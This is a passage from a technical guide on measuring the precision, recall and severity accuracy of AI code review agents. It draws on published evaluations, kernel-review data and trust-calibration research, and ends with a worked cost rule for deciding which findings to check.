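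Anthropic has published much larger comparisons, though for a different task. Its models searched whole open-source projects for security flaws, and professional security researchers then checked the reports. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that these researchers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%.

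Agreement on severity doesn't show how often the flaws are real. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model flagged sound code. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, partly fills that gap. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. They therefore upheld about 62% of the ratings, judged 28% of the findings real but less serious, and rejected 9% as invalid.

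Anthropic (2026) has since published a full table on its dashboard. As of 2 November, it covered 1,868 findings that outside security firms had rated:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Exact agreement is 88%, and the linearly weighted kappa is about 0.77, far above the 0.315 for Tufano and colleagues' two developers. But the firms agreed with 96% of Claude's "high" ratings and only 56% of its "critical" ones. Claude also over-rated three times as many findings as it under-rated.

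The dashboard probably makes Claude's ratings look better than they are. Among real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% in that range, compared with 69% in the May update. The models may have improved, but the selection of findings also differs. The dashboard's table includes only findings that Anthropic has reported to a project or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes severe findings, so a flaw that a firm downgraded to medium is less likely to appear. Anthropic records Claude's rating before the outside review but doesn't say whether the firms see it before giving their own.

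The software's maintainers agree with Claude's ratings much less than outside firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In the dashboard's comparison with outside firms, Claude rated 77% high or critical, and the firms 76%.

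Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 27 published flaws, using figures compiled by a software supply chain company. Claude's rating differed from the final one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" kept that rating.

In two of those cases, Claude gave too little weight to the access an attacker would already need. In Temporal, a system for running long tasks, it reported a critical flaw that let an attacker control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. In the storage program MinIO, Claude rated a flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high, and the maintainers settled on medium. That attack requires the main administrative credential and gives only read access.

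Maintainers have their own bias, since a critical flaw reflects badly on their project. But they know how people install and use the software. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy generally defers to them on severity, with exceptions such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. For a team reviewing its own pull requests, the maintainers' ratings are the better guide to what to expect, because the team also knows how its software is used and the agent may not. Garrity suggests that a prompt written by an expert in severity could narrow the gap, but he didn't test one.

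Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to make severity ratings easier to explain. An assessor answers fixed questions, such as what access an attacker needs and whether the flaw exposes data, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Temporal's maintainers gave their flaw 2.3. Two assessors can still answer a question differently and get different scores, but they can compare their answers to see where they disagree.

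Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, criticised Anthropic for publishing severity levels without the answers to the rubric's four questions, which leaves outsiders unable to trace the cause of a disagreement. A team that records only "high" or "low" will have the same problem, so it should keep those answers too.

### Severity-weighted scores

The severity weights that Kumar and colleagues use (4 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low) also give a severity-weighted F1 score. The ordinary F1 score can also be written in terms of right findings (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed defects (FN), and the weighted version replaces each count with a sum of weights:

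F1 score = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

On the order list, the agent found 3 of the 7 weighted points. The ownership check it missed was rated critical and was worth the other 4. Its false alarms, F2 and F4, were both labeled "critical", so they count for 4 points each, or 8 in total. The weighted score is 6 / (6 + 8 + 4) = 0.33, compared with 0.57 unweighted. The lower score makes sense because the review missed the worst defect and raised two serious false alarms.

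A false alarm has no true severity, so its weight has to come from the tool's own label or from a fixed number. Kumar and colleagues don't specify which they used. If the agent had labelled both false alarms "low", its weighted score would have been 6 / (6 + 1 + 4) = 0.55. A vendor could therefore raise its tool's score by giving doubtful findings lower labels, without removing any false alarms.

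The weights also magnify disagreements between raters. If a second developer rates the ownership check high instead of critical, the agent's weighted recall rises from 3/7 (43%) to 3/5 (60%). The choice of weights is just as debatable. With these weights, finding eight low-severity defects makes up for missing one critical defect, which few teams would accept if the critical one exposed their customers' orders.

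Weighting bugs by severity can change which tool scores higher. In Kumar and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the ordinary F1 score, 0.365 to 0.343, but Sonnet won on the weighted score, 0.543 to 0.485. The paper's headline conclusion that Haiku is the better reviewer therefore depends on counting minor and critical bugs equally. The weighted result isn't clearly more reliable, because it uses the same doubtful answer key for real pull requests.

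Counting the defects found and missed at each severity level avoids having to choose weights. For the order list, the counts would show that the agent found the one high-severity defect and the one medium-severity defect but missed the only critical one.

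## Measuring a tool's accuracy on your own code

A team can estimate a tool's precision on its own code by checking a random sample of the tool's findings. Published tests can't give the team this estimate because their results depend heavily on the code and the ground truth used. Recall takes more work to estimate because the team first needs a set of known bugs.

### Precision from a random sample

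The protocol has six steps.

1. Define which findings the result will describe, for example everything the tool posted on the main repository in the last three months. Include findings that developers ignored.
2. Use a random number generator to pick 120 of them.
3. Write the labelling rules before anyone reads a finding. The rules should say what evidence confirms a defect, and whether complaints about style, pre-existing defects and real defects with a wrong line number count as right.
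4. Have two people label every finding separately as confirmed, refuted or undecided. Neither should see the other's labels or the pull request author's response.
5. Settle disagreements with a test or a specification. If neither settles a case, leave it undecided.
6. Report all three counts, with a confidence interval for the precision.

Asking the pull request's author is not a reliable substitute for step 4, even though the author knows the code best. The delivery company DoorDash asked authors when it built DashBench, a benchmark made from its own past pull requests. Its engineers missed valid issues and accepted weak claims, so the company compared their labels with a model's verdicts and re-examined the evidence by hand wherever the two disagreed. It also found that people's attention fades quickly when they label complex cases. Labeling 120 findings at 15 minutes each would take two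 people 30 hours apiece, so they should spread the work over several weeks.

Suppose the team confirms 84 findings, refutes 24 and leaves 12 undecided. The confirmed share is 84/120, or 70%. A different random sample would have given a somewhat different figure, and the Wilson interval shows how different. With p for the observed share, n for the number of findings and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

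interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 84 of 120, the Wilson interval is about 61% to 77%. If the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable on small samples. If a team confirms 10 findings out of 10, the textbook interval is 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

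The 70% precision figure counts the 12 undecided findings as wrong. If all 12 were right, precision would be 80%. Excluding them gives 84/108, or 78%, but this assumes that undecided findings are right as often as the others, which may well be false because they are harder to check. Reporting 70% confirmed, 20% refuted and 10% undecided avoids the assumption.

The formula for the interval also assumes that findings are independent. If the tool misunderstands a library and posts five wrong findings about it on one pull request, those five are closer to one mistake than to five. If a sample has many such clusters, the interval should be wider than the formula gives. Labelling mistakes add error that formulas for random sampling don't include.

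A sample of 120 is enough for a rough overall figure, but the evidence becomes thin once the team splits it by category:

| Category | Confirmed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 38 of 50 | 76% | 63% to 86% |
| Error handling | 25 of 35 | 71% | 55% to 84% |
| Performance | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Security | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% to 80% |

The intervals for security and logic overlap so much that the tool's apparently weaker performance on security could easily be luck. Splitting by severity also gives wide intervals. If the tool labelled six of the findings critical and the team confirmed five, the interval would run from 44% to 97%.

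To estimate the precision of security findings to within about 10 percentage points, the team would need to label about 90 of them. It can sample extra security findings to reach that number, but must then weight each category by its share of the tool's whole output when calculating overall precision. Otherwise the extra findings would skew the overall precision towards that of security findings.

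### Replaying past bugs

For recall, the team can run the tool on old pull requests that are known to have introduced bugs. It starts from bug fixes and traces each one back to its origin with `git blame`, a command that lists the last commit to change each line of a file. Suppose the shop fixed F1, the skipped first page, in commit 5e1a7c2 by editing line 11. This command shows who last changed that line before the fix:

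`git blame -L 11,11 5e1a7c2^ -- orders.py`

The `^` selects the version just before the fix. The team then looks up the pull request that contained the commit.

This tracing can go wrong in several ways. If someone reformatted line 11 after the bug appeared, `git blame` points to the reformatting commit. Adding `-w` ignores changes to spacing, and `--ignore-rev` skips a commit that the team knows is harmless. The missing ownership check is harder to trace because its fix only adds lines, so there is no old line to look up. Sometimes the faulty line was correct when its author wrote it. If another team later changed `cached_total` so that it could return nothing, line 14 would start to fail, and tracing a fix to line 14 would lead to a pull request that had no bug.

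A test is the best protection against these errors. If the test for the bug passes on the code from before the suspected pull request and fails on the code after it, that pull request introduced the bug. `git bisect` can automate the search by running the test on old versions until it finds the first that fails. Without a test, someone has to read each fix alongside the pull request suspected of causing the bug. This is worth the time, given how many traced pairs Yang and colleagues had to reject for CRBugBench.

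The team then restores the repository to its state at the time of each pull request, removes all later history, and runs the tool with the original title and description. The prompt should not reveal that there is a bug. A finding counts as a hit if it describes the known bug.

If the tool finds 22 of 40 bugs, its recall is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 69%. The tool could therefore miss most bugs or catch more than two thirds of them.

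The model may also have seen the fix during training, in which case the test partly measures memory. The research organisation Epoch AI raises this concern about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories, and asks whether results on it carry over to private code. The risk is lower for a team whose code has never been public. Other teams should choose bugs fixed after the model's training data ends, and block internet access during the replay.

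The tool's instructions can also contain answers. If the team added "check that page 1 starts with the first record" to the project's review prompt in response to F1, replaying F1 with that prompt would prove very little. The test should use instructions written before the fix or leave the bug out.

### Seeding bugs on purpose

A young project may not have 40 traceable bugs. It can instead seed defects into copies of real pull requests, and delete the copies afterwards so that nobody merges them by accident. No model can have been trained on these defects.

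Seeded bugs tend to be too easy to find, as the published tests with injected bugs suggest. A team can make them more realistic by imitating its own past bugs, for example by putting the mistake behind F1 into the code that pages through invoices. The person who writes the bugs should not also score the results, since they are likely to accept a vague comment as a match.

The number of bugs per pull request also matters. *AI code review benchmarks*, by Qodo, which sells a review tool, describes the company's benchmark of 100 real pull requests with 580 injected issues. With an average of nearly six issues in each, an agent that comments everywhere will hit many of them. One seeded bug per pull request is closer to ordinary work. The team should also include some pull requests with no seeded bug, to see how much the tool comments on sound code. DoorDash does this with changes that have almost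 no real problems.

### Estimating the defects nobody found

Replays and seeded bugs measure recall on a list of defects that the team prepared. To estimate recall on current pull requests, the team needs to know how many defects they contain, including those nobody has found.

One approach is to pool the findings of many reviewers. DoorDash ran ten configurations of its tool and of simpler ones on 105 pull requests and collected 832 distinct real issues. Its production reviewer found 53.6% of them, weighted by severity. But the pool leaves out any defect that no reviewer reported, so the production reviewer's true recall is probably lower.

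You can use two independent reviews of the same code to estimate how many defects both missed. Biologists use the same calculation, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second sample. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections.

Suppose a human and a tool separately review the same ten pull requests. After the team has removed false alarms, the human has found 12 defects and the tool 15, with 6 in common. The tool therefore found half of the human's 12. If those 12 are typical of all the defects, the tool found half of all the defects too, and since it found 15, there are about 30:

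total ≈ 12 × 15 / 6 = 30

Together the two reviews found 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different defects, which leaves about 9 of the estimated 30 that neither found. The tool's estimated recall is 15/30, or 50%, and the human's is 12/30, or 40%.

With counts this small, changing the overlap by one shifts the estimate considerably. An overlap of 5 instead of 6 would give 36 defects, and an overlap of 7 would give about 26. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) recommends at least four inspectors for suitable estimates, which few teams can spare. Pooling counts from more pull requests makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias described next.

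The calculation assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that relax this assumption, but they need more than two reviewers to work well. With two reviewers, the estimate is too low whenever both tend to find the same easy defects.

For example, suppose there are really 36 defects, 9 easy and 27 hard:

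| | Present | Human finds | Tool finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hard | 27 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 12 | 15 | 6 |

The formula works within each row: 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 and 6 × 9 / 2 = 27, or 36 in all. Applied to the totals, it gives only 30, because the easy bugs make up most of the overlap. There were 15 defects that neither reviewer found, but an estimate of 30 implies 9. CRBugBench suggests that this is usual, since agents did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed. The team should therefore treat 30 as a low estimate. The estimate could instead be too high if the human looked only for design problems and the tool only for crashes, because their findings would overlap less than chance predicts.

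The human must also finish reviewing before seeing the tool's review. If the human reads it first and therefore reports three more of the defects the tool found, the human's count rises to 15 and the overlap to 9, so the estimated total falls to 15 × 15 / 9 = 25. The two reviews still contain the same 21 defects, but the number missed by both appears to fall from 9 to 4, and the tool's recall appears to rise from 50% to 60%.

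The same assumption of independence overstates how many defects repeated automated reviews find. *Context Engineering* calculates that two tools that each find 55% of defects would together find 1 − 0.45 × 0.45, or about 80%. By the same calculation, three reviews that each find 57.3% would together find 92%. When Yang and colleagues combined three such reviews by one model, recall rose only to 60.8%. Their limit of five findings per review explains some of the shortfall, but three runs of one model are also likely to miss the same bugs.

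### What an acceptance rate measures

All of this takes days of work, whereas a review platform can report the acceptance rate with no extra work. The rate is a poor substitute for precision, since developers accept and reject comments for reasons other than correctness. It also doesn't measure recall, because it covers only the findings the tool made, not the problems it missed.

Cihan and colleagues studied a large deployment of a GPT-4-based code review tool at Beko, a home appliance company. They analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects. The tool had reviewed 1,568 of them. Before closing a pull request, developers had to label each of the tool's comments "Resolved" if they had implemented the suggestion, "Won't Fix" if it was faulty or impossible to implement, or "Closed" if they had not implemented it for some other reason.

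The researchers examined 1,408 labelled comments on merged pull requests. Developers had marked 73.8% as Resolved, 21.3% as Won't Fix and the rest as Closed. The sample is large enough to give a confidence interval of about 71% to 76% for the Resolved share, but it is unclear what the labels mean.

The number of commits gives reason to doubt the Resolved labels. Developers marked about 1,040 comments as Resolved, yet the study counts only 157 commits made after comments from the tool or a human reviewer. That would be more than six resolved comments per commit, although the tool left an average of only 3.65 comments on each pull request. The commit count may cover fewer pull requests than the labels do. Otherwise, developers must have marked many comments as Resolved without changing the code, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

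Developers resolved 55% of comments in one project and 90% in another, but those in the first project rated the automated reviews higher, at 4.04 out of 5 compared with 3.00. This may be chance, since the ratings cover only 38 pull requests across all three projects. Still, a team that treated the Resolved share as precision would conclude that the tool was far better in the project where developers rated it lower.

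The claim that Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, which ITPro reported, has a larger gap. It comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of the review service. The share marked incorrect depends on two things:

share marked incorrect = share that is wrong × share of the wrong ones that someone marks

If 30% of findings were wrong and engineers marked 3% of those, they would mark 0.9% of all findings. The claim would still be true, but the tool's precision would be 70%. If engineers marked every wrong finding, precision would be above 99%. We can't tell from the announcement which case is closer to the truth, because an engineer may have confirmed an unmarked finding, fixed it without checking, or never read it. The same page reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to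 54%, which shows that the tool comments often but doesn't measure whether its comments are correct.

A team can learn more from its acceptance rate by checking a sample of accepted findings and a sample of the rest. Suppose developers accept 70% of findings and reject or ignore the other 30%. The team checks 60 findings from each group and confirms 54 of the accepted ones (90%) and 24 of the others (40%). Estimated precision is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. After that, the team can use the acceptance rate as a low-effort way to detect changes. If it drops from 70% to 50% in a month, something has changed, though it may be the developers' habits rather than the tool.

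### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Testing against later fixes can work on a codebase as large as the Linux kernel, but false alarms are harder to measure. Kernel developers send changes, called patches, to mailing lists instead of opening pull requests. Sashiko, an open-source review agent built by Google engineers, reviews these patches.

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag naming the commit that introduced it, so someone who understood the bug has already traced its origin, though they may have used `git blame`. Gushchin (2026) reports in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs with these tags, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. With 1,000 bugs, the sampling error is about 3 points either way.

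Gushchin didn't filter the bugs, so no one could pick easy ones. But the set therefore includes build failures and performance problems that a reviewer could hardly spot by reading code, which lowers the score. The same agent will tend to have higher recall on a test that screens out such cases, as CRBugBench does with vague bug reports.

Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the project's documentation, gives the figure as 53.6%. The set contains only bugs that human reviewers missed, because a bug caught before the merge never needs a later fix. Human recall on it is therefore zero by construction, so the result doesn't support the documentation's suggestion that Sashiko is in some sense already above the human level. It does show that the agent can add something to human review, provided that its model didn't memorize the fixes in training. Kernel fixes are public, and neither the announcement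 nor the documentation rules out that Gemini was trained on some of them.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The documentation gives a false alarm rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most false alarms as a gray zone. In a reply to the announcement, Stoakes (2026), a kernel maintainer, estimated that about half the comments on one of his patch series were noise. Both estimates could be right, because a maintainer may call a correct but trivial comment noise. Written labelling rules would separate false comments from trivial ones, and a random sample of patch series would show whether his was typical.

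Gushchin would like a vetted set of perfect commits, on which every finding would be a false alarm. Stoakes doubts that the kernel has any perfect commits. Labelling the findings, as in the protocol above, avoids the need for perfect code but takes time from people who know the kernel well.

A later dispute was about whether to measure accuracy per review or per comment. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft engineer, summarises it from Daroc Alden's article for LWN, a Linux news site. Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing memory-management patches, cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Stoakes objected that this counted reviews, not comments. If ten reviews contain three findings each, and six of the reviews include one real bug each, the hit rate per review is 60%, but only 6 of the 30 findings are real bugs,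 a precision of 20%.

The blog post also sorts 466 of Sashiko's findings by what they concern. About 72% were about the patch itself, 12% were about how the patch interacts with existing code, 9% were about pre-existing defects, and the rest fitted no category. Findings about pre-existing defects were concentrated in 19% of reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. How a team counts these findings could therefore change its measured precision by several points, and by far more on a few pull requests. The sorting relied on phrases such as "not introduced by this patch", so it depends on the agent having recognised that a defect was old. It also doesn't show whether any finding was correct.

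### When to measure again

A measurement applies only to one version of a tool on one codebase. Sashiko's recall rose by about 20 points in two months, which Gushchin attributes to improvements in the models, the review procedure and the prompts. A team should repeat its tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. Hosted services may switch models on their own, so it helps to record the model version with every review and to repeat a small test on a schedule.

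Changes can also make a tool worse. DoorDash's reviewer uses one model, the scout, to mark suspicious code and another to investigate it. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the investigator, switching the scout from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the newer Claude Sonnet 5 cut real findings from 504 to 226, weighted recall from 53.6% to 32.9%, and weighted precision from 87.0% to 80.8%. DoorDash tested both versions on the same pull requests. It chose demanding ones, so these figures don't describe its everyday reviews.

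Replaying the same bugs makes a comparison fairer, but a small set is still not enough to detect small changes. Suppose the old model found 22 of the 40 bugs and a new model finds 26, including 7 that the old one missed, but misses 3 that the old one found. If the two models were equally good, each of those 10 bugs would be equally likely to be found by either one, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would happen about 34% of the time. The team can't yet conclude that the new model is better.

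Some of the gains and losses may come from random variation rather than the model change, since the same agent can find different bugs on each run. The team should run each version several times on every bug and average the results. DoorDash recommends combining the findings of repeated runs, but this overstates the recall developers will get if the live tool reviews each pull request only once.

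The codebase changes as well. If the shop moves its payment code to a new language, the tool's score on 40 bugs in the old language is a poor guide to how well it reviews the new code. DoorDash plans to retire stale cases and add new ones continuously. New cases also protect against tuning the prompt to the test. If the team keeps adjusting its instructions until the tool finds the same 40 bugs, recall on those bugs will rise even if the tool gets no better at finding others. The team can detect this by setting aside 20 of the bugs and scoring the tool on them only after the prompt is final.

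## Deciding which findings to check when quality is mixed

When an AI code review tool has a measured precision of 70%, a reviewer can expect about three in ten of its findings to be wrong, without knowing which ones. Checking every finding can take longer than reading the change, but a reviewer who checks none will act on wrong findings or discard right ones. The reviewer therefore has to decide how much to trust each finding.

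### Calibrated trust

Pilots and factory operators had to decide how far to trust automation long before code reviewers did. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

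In code review, overreliance means accepting wrong findings or assuming code is sound because the tool reported nothing, and underreliance means dismissing correct findings. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and the two can differ. A reviewer who distrusts a tool may still accept its findings when busy, because checking them takes time.

A reviewer's trust in a tool can also match its average accuracy but be wrong for each kind of finding. Suppose a tool posts equal numbers of logic and security findings, and 90% of the logic findings and 30% of the security findings are correct. A reviewer who gives every finding a 60% chance of being correct has the right average, but trusts the logic findings too little and the security findings too much. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that follows the abilities of each part of a system, and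 temporal specificity for trust that follows changes over time. For a review agent, this means setting trust separately for each kind of finding in each kind of code change, and revising it when the model changes.

Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, a later article on automated driving, keeps these definitions and describes calibrated trust as the absence of both misuse and disuse, but calls research on how people reach it rather scarce. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, in which people defer to a system even when they have evidence against it. A reviewer who accepted F2, the division by zero, with line 5 visible would be making that mistake.

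Developers' preferences about a tool can conflict with calibration. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten people at the car software company WirelessCar tried two versions of an assistant. They generally preferred the version that gave its own review first, especially for large or unfamiliar pull requests. But agents miss more bugs in large changes, and someone who doesn't know the code is less able to notice a wrong finding.

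### A rule for accepting, dismissing or checking

A reviewer can accept a finding unchecked, dismiss it unchecked or check it. The cheapest choice depends on four estimates:

- p is the chance that the finding is right.
- A is the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, such as a needless edit that breaks working code.
- M is the cost of dismissing it if it is right, which is the harm the defect does minus the time the fix would have taken.
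- c is the cost of a conclusive check.

Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)A on average. Dismissing goes wrong with probability p and costs pM. Checking always costs c. Here are three findings from the order list, with invented costs in minutes:

| Finding | p | A | M | c | Accept: (1 − p)A | Dismiss: pM | Check: c | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3: connection left open | 0.7 | 60 | 600 | 12 | 18 | 420 | 12 | Check |
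| F5: poor name `tmp` | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Accept unchecked |
| F4: SQL injection | 0.1 | 60 | 1,000 | 12 | 54 | 100 | 12 | Check |

F3 is probably right, but it is still worth checking, because a 30% chance of wasting an hour is an expected loss of 18 minutes and the check takes only 12. For F5, p is the chance that colleagues would agree about the name. Finding out would take longer than renaming the variable, so the reviewer should just rename it. F4 is probably wrong, since the reviewer can already see the placeholder on line 9, but it is still worth checking because dismissing a real injection would be so harmful.

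The estimates don't have to be precise, because checking is the best option whenever p lies between c/M and 1 − c/A. For F3, that range runs from 12/600, or 2%, to 1 − 12/60, or 80%. A reviewer who can't decide whether p is 40% or 70% would check F3 either way.

Under this rule, if the checking time c is more than AM/(A + M), checking is never the option with the lowest expected time, whatever the value of p. For F3, this limit is about 55 minutes.

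Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a similar formula for OpenAI's review agent, which they helped to train. It sets the value of showing someone a finding:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This formula subtracts verification time for every finding, but a reviewer can choose not to check some of them. F5's value is 0.5 × 4 − 5 = −3 minutes, even before subtracting the time lost to a false alarm. If people are going to check comments like F5, the agent shouldn't post them.

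### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that a check always shows whether a finding is correct. Suppose the test for F3 gives a clear answer only half the time and no information otherwise. Checking then takes 12 minutes plus half of the 18 minutes that accepting F3 would take, or 21 in all, so accepting it unchecked takes slightly less time. Inconclusive checks are most likely with race conditions and other defects that are hard to reproduce.

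It also assumes that A is more than the time it takes to read and ignore a comment. In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026) disputes the common view that developers ignore false alarms, which therefore waste time but do no damage. If Sashiko, the kernel's review agent, catches half the bugs but its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many, the code gets worse. These numbers are hypothetical, but acting on a review broke working code in Imbue's experiment, which shows that A can be large.

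Some harms can't be measured in minutes. If a defect could expose every customer's orders, the team may decide to check every finding of that kind, whatever p is, because an average is a poor guide to a loss the company couldn't survive.

The reviewer who decides whether to check a finding spends the 12 minutes today, but somebody else may spend the 600 next month. A reviewer under pressure may therefore dismiss findings that the team would want checked. One remedy is for the team to set A and M in advance for common kinds of finding.

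Finally, the rule treats findings one at a time, but in practice checks share work. The sixty stored orders that test F1 are also needed for F4, so the second check takes less time than the first.

### Estimating p

The best starting point is the tool's measured precision for the finding's category on the team's own code. In the sample of 120 findings described earlier, security findings had a precision of 60%, with an interval from 36% to 80%. The interval is wide, but with the costs given for F3, checking is the cheapest option throughout it, so labelling more findings wouldn't change the decision.

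The reviewer can then adjust p for what the finding depends on. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers linked incorrect AI feedback to missing knowledge of the project's unwritten rules, and 28% to code or documentation outside the pull request. A finding that depends on a convention or on another team's service should therefore get a lower p than one a reader can follow within a single function.

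The size and type of the change matter less for p than they might seem to. The CRBugBench results on large diffs and bug fixes concern the bugs that agents miss, so they don't show that the findings posted on such changes are more often wrong. They are a reason not to assume that such a change is free of bugs when an agent posts no findings.

The age of a finding also matters, because false reports accumulate. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, observed that developers fix the real defects a tool reports and tend to leave the false ones. Suppose an agent posts 100 findings, 70 of them correct, and developers fix 60 of those 70. Only 10 of the remaining 40 are correct, so p, the share of findings that are correct, has fallen from 70% to 25% even though the agent hasn't changed.

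### Whether stated confidence helps

Some agents report how confident they are in a finding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a review agent that is "92% confident" it has found a null pointer bug, on a team that automatically blocks merges when confidence is above 85%. This works only if the confidence levels are calibrated, meaning findings given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

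Confidence levels are useful for choosing which findings to check only if they have discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that right findings tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time and gives every finding 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels give no basis for choosing between findings. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right finding as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The agent that always answers 70% scores 0.21, while an equally accurate agent that gives right findings 95% and wrong ones 30% scores 0.03.

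Direct evidence for review agents is scarce. The closest test is *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), which studied seven models trained to classify code. The two tasks were labeling C functions as vulnerable or clean and sorting programs by type of failure. The study tested whether each of 13 measures of uncertainty could separate the answers to accept from those to pass to a person. Even strong measures were poor at separating right from wrong among the most confident answers, which people are most likely to accept unchecked.

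Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried three standard ways of correcting the confidence scores. These often improved calibration but didn't consistently improve the choice of which answers to accept. Part of the reason is that such methods mostly stretch or squeeze the scale, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one usually still does afterwards.

The models had at most 7 billion parameters and were only 60% to 64% accurate on vulnerabilities, so current agents may do better. But research on larger models gives some reason for caution. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 popular models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) calls calibration underexplored in software engineering and cites studies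 in which models' confidence often didn't match whether the code they generated worked. Yang and colleagues list agents with well-calibrated uncertainty as a goal for future research.

A comment's wording may help indicate whether it is right. In a reply to iabervon, another LWN reader had yet to see Sashiko be wrong when it firmly called something a bug that must be fixed, and found its hedged comments weaker. That is one person's impression, and there are counterexamples. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which give coding agents guidance about a project. In one case, a human objected that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist, while the agent OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's good points.

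A team can measure this on its own labelled sample. Suppose 60 of the 120 findings came with a stated confidence of about 92%, but only 45 of those 60, or 75%, were right. The reviewer should then use 75% for such findings. This changes the decision for a finding like F3, where accepting a wrong finding loses 60 minutes and checking takes 12. At 92%, the expected loss from accepting without a check is 0.08 × 60, or about 5 minutes, which is less than the check takes. At 75%, the expected loss rises to 15 minutes, so checking is better.

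### Working through the order list

The reviewer writes down the estimates for every finding in the review before checking any of them. F1, F2 and F6 get a p of 0.76, the precision of logic findings in the team's sample. When time is short, it is best to start with the findings that save the most minutes per minute of checking. The saving is the number of minutes the less time-consuming unchecked option would take, minus c. For F4, it is 54 − 12 = 42 minutes for 12 minutes of checking, or 3.5 minutes saved per minute.

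| Order | Finding | p | A | M | c | Accept | Dismiss | Saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F4: SQL injection | 0.1 | 60 | 1,000 | 12 | 54 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 2 | F1: page 1 skips 50 orders | 0.76 | 120 | 900 | 8 | 29 | 684 | 2.6 |
| 3 | F2: division by zero | 0.76 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 23 | 1.4 |
| 4 | F3: connection left open | 0.7 | 60 | 600 | 12 | 18 | 420 | 0.5 |
| 5 | F6: totals never expire | 0.76 | 90 | 120 | 15 | 22 | 91 | 0.4 |
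| – | F5: poor name `tmp` | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Don't check |

The five checks take 48 minutes. Accepting the same five findings unchecked would take about 125 minutes on average. A reviewer with only 21 minutes would check F4, F1 and F2, and accept F3 and F6 unchecked.

Each finding then gets a short reply that gives the verdict and the evidence:

| Finding | Reply |
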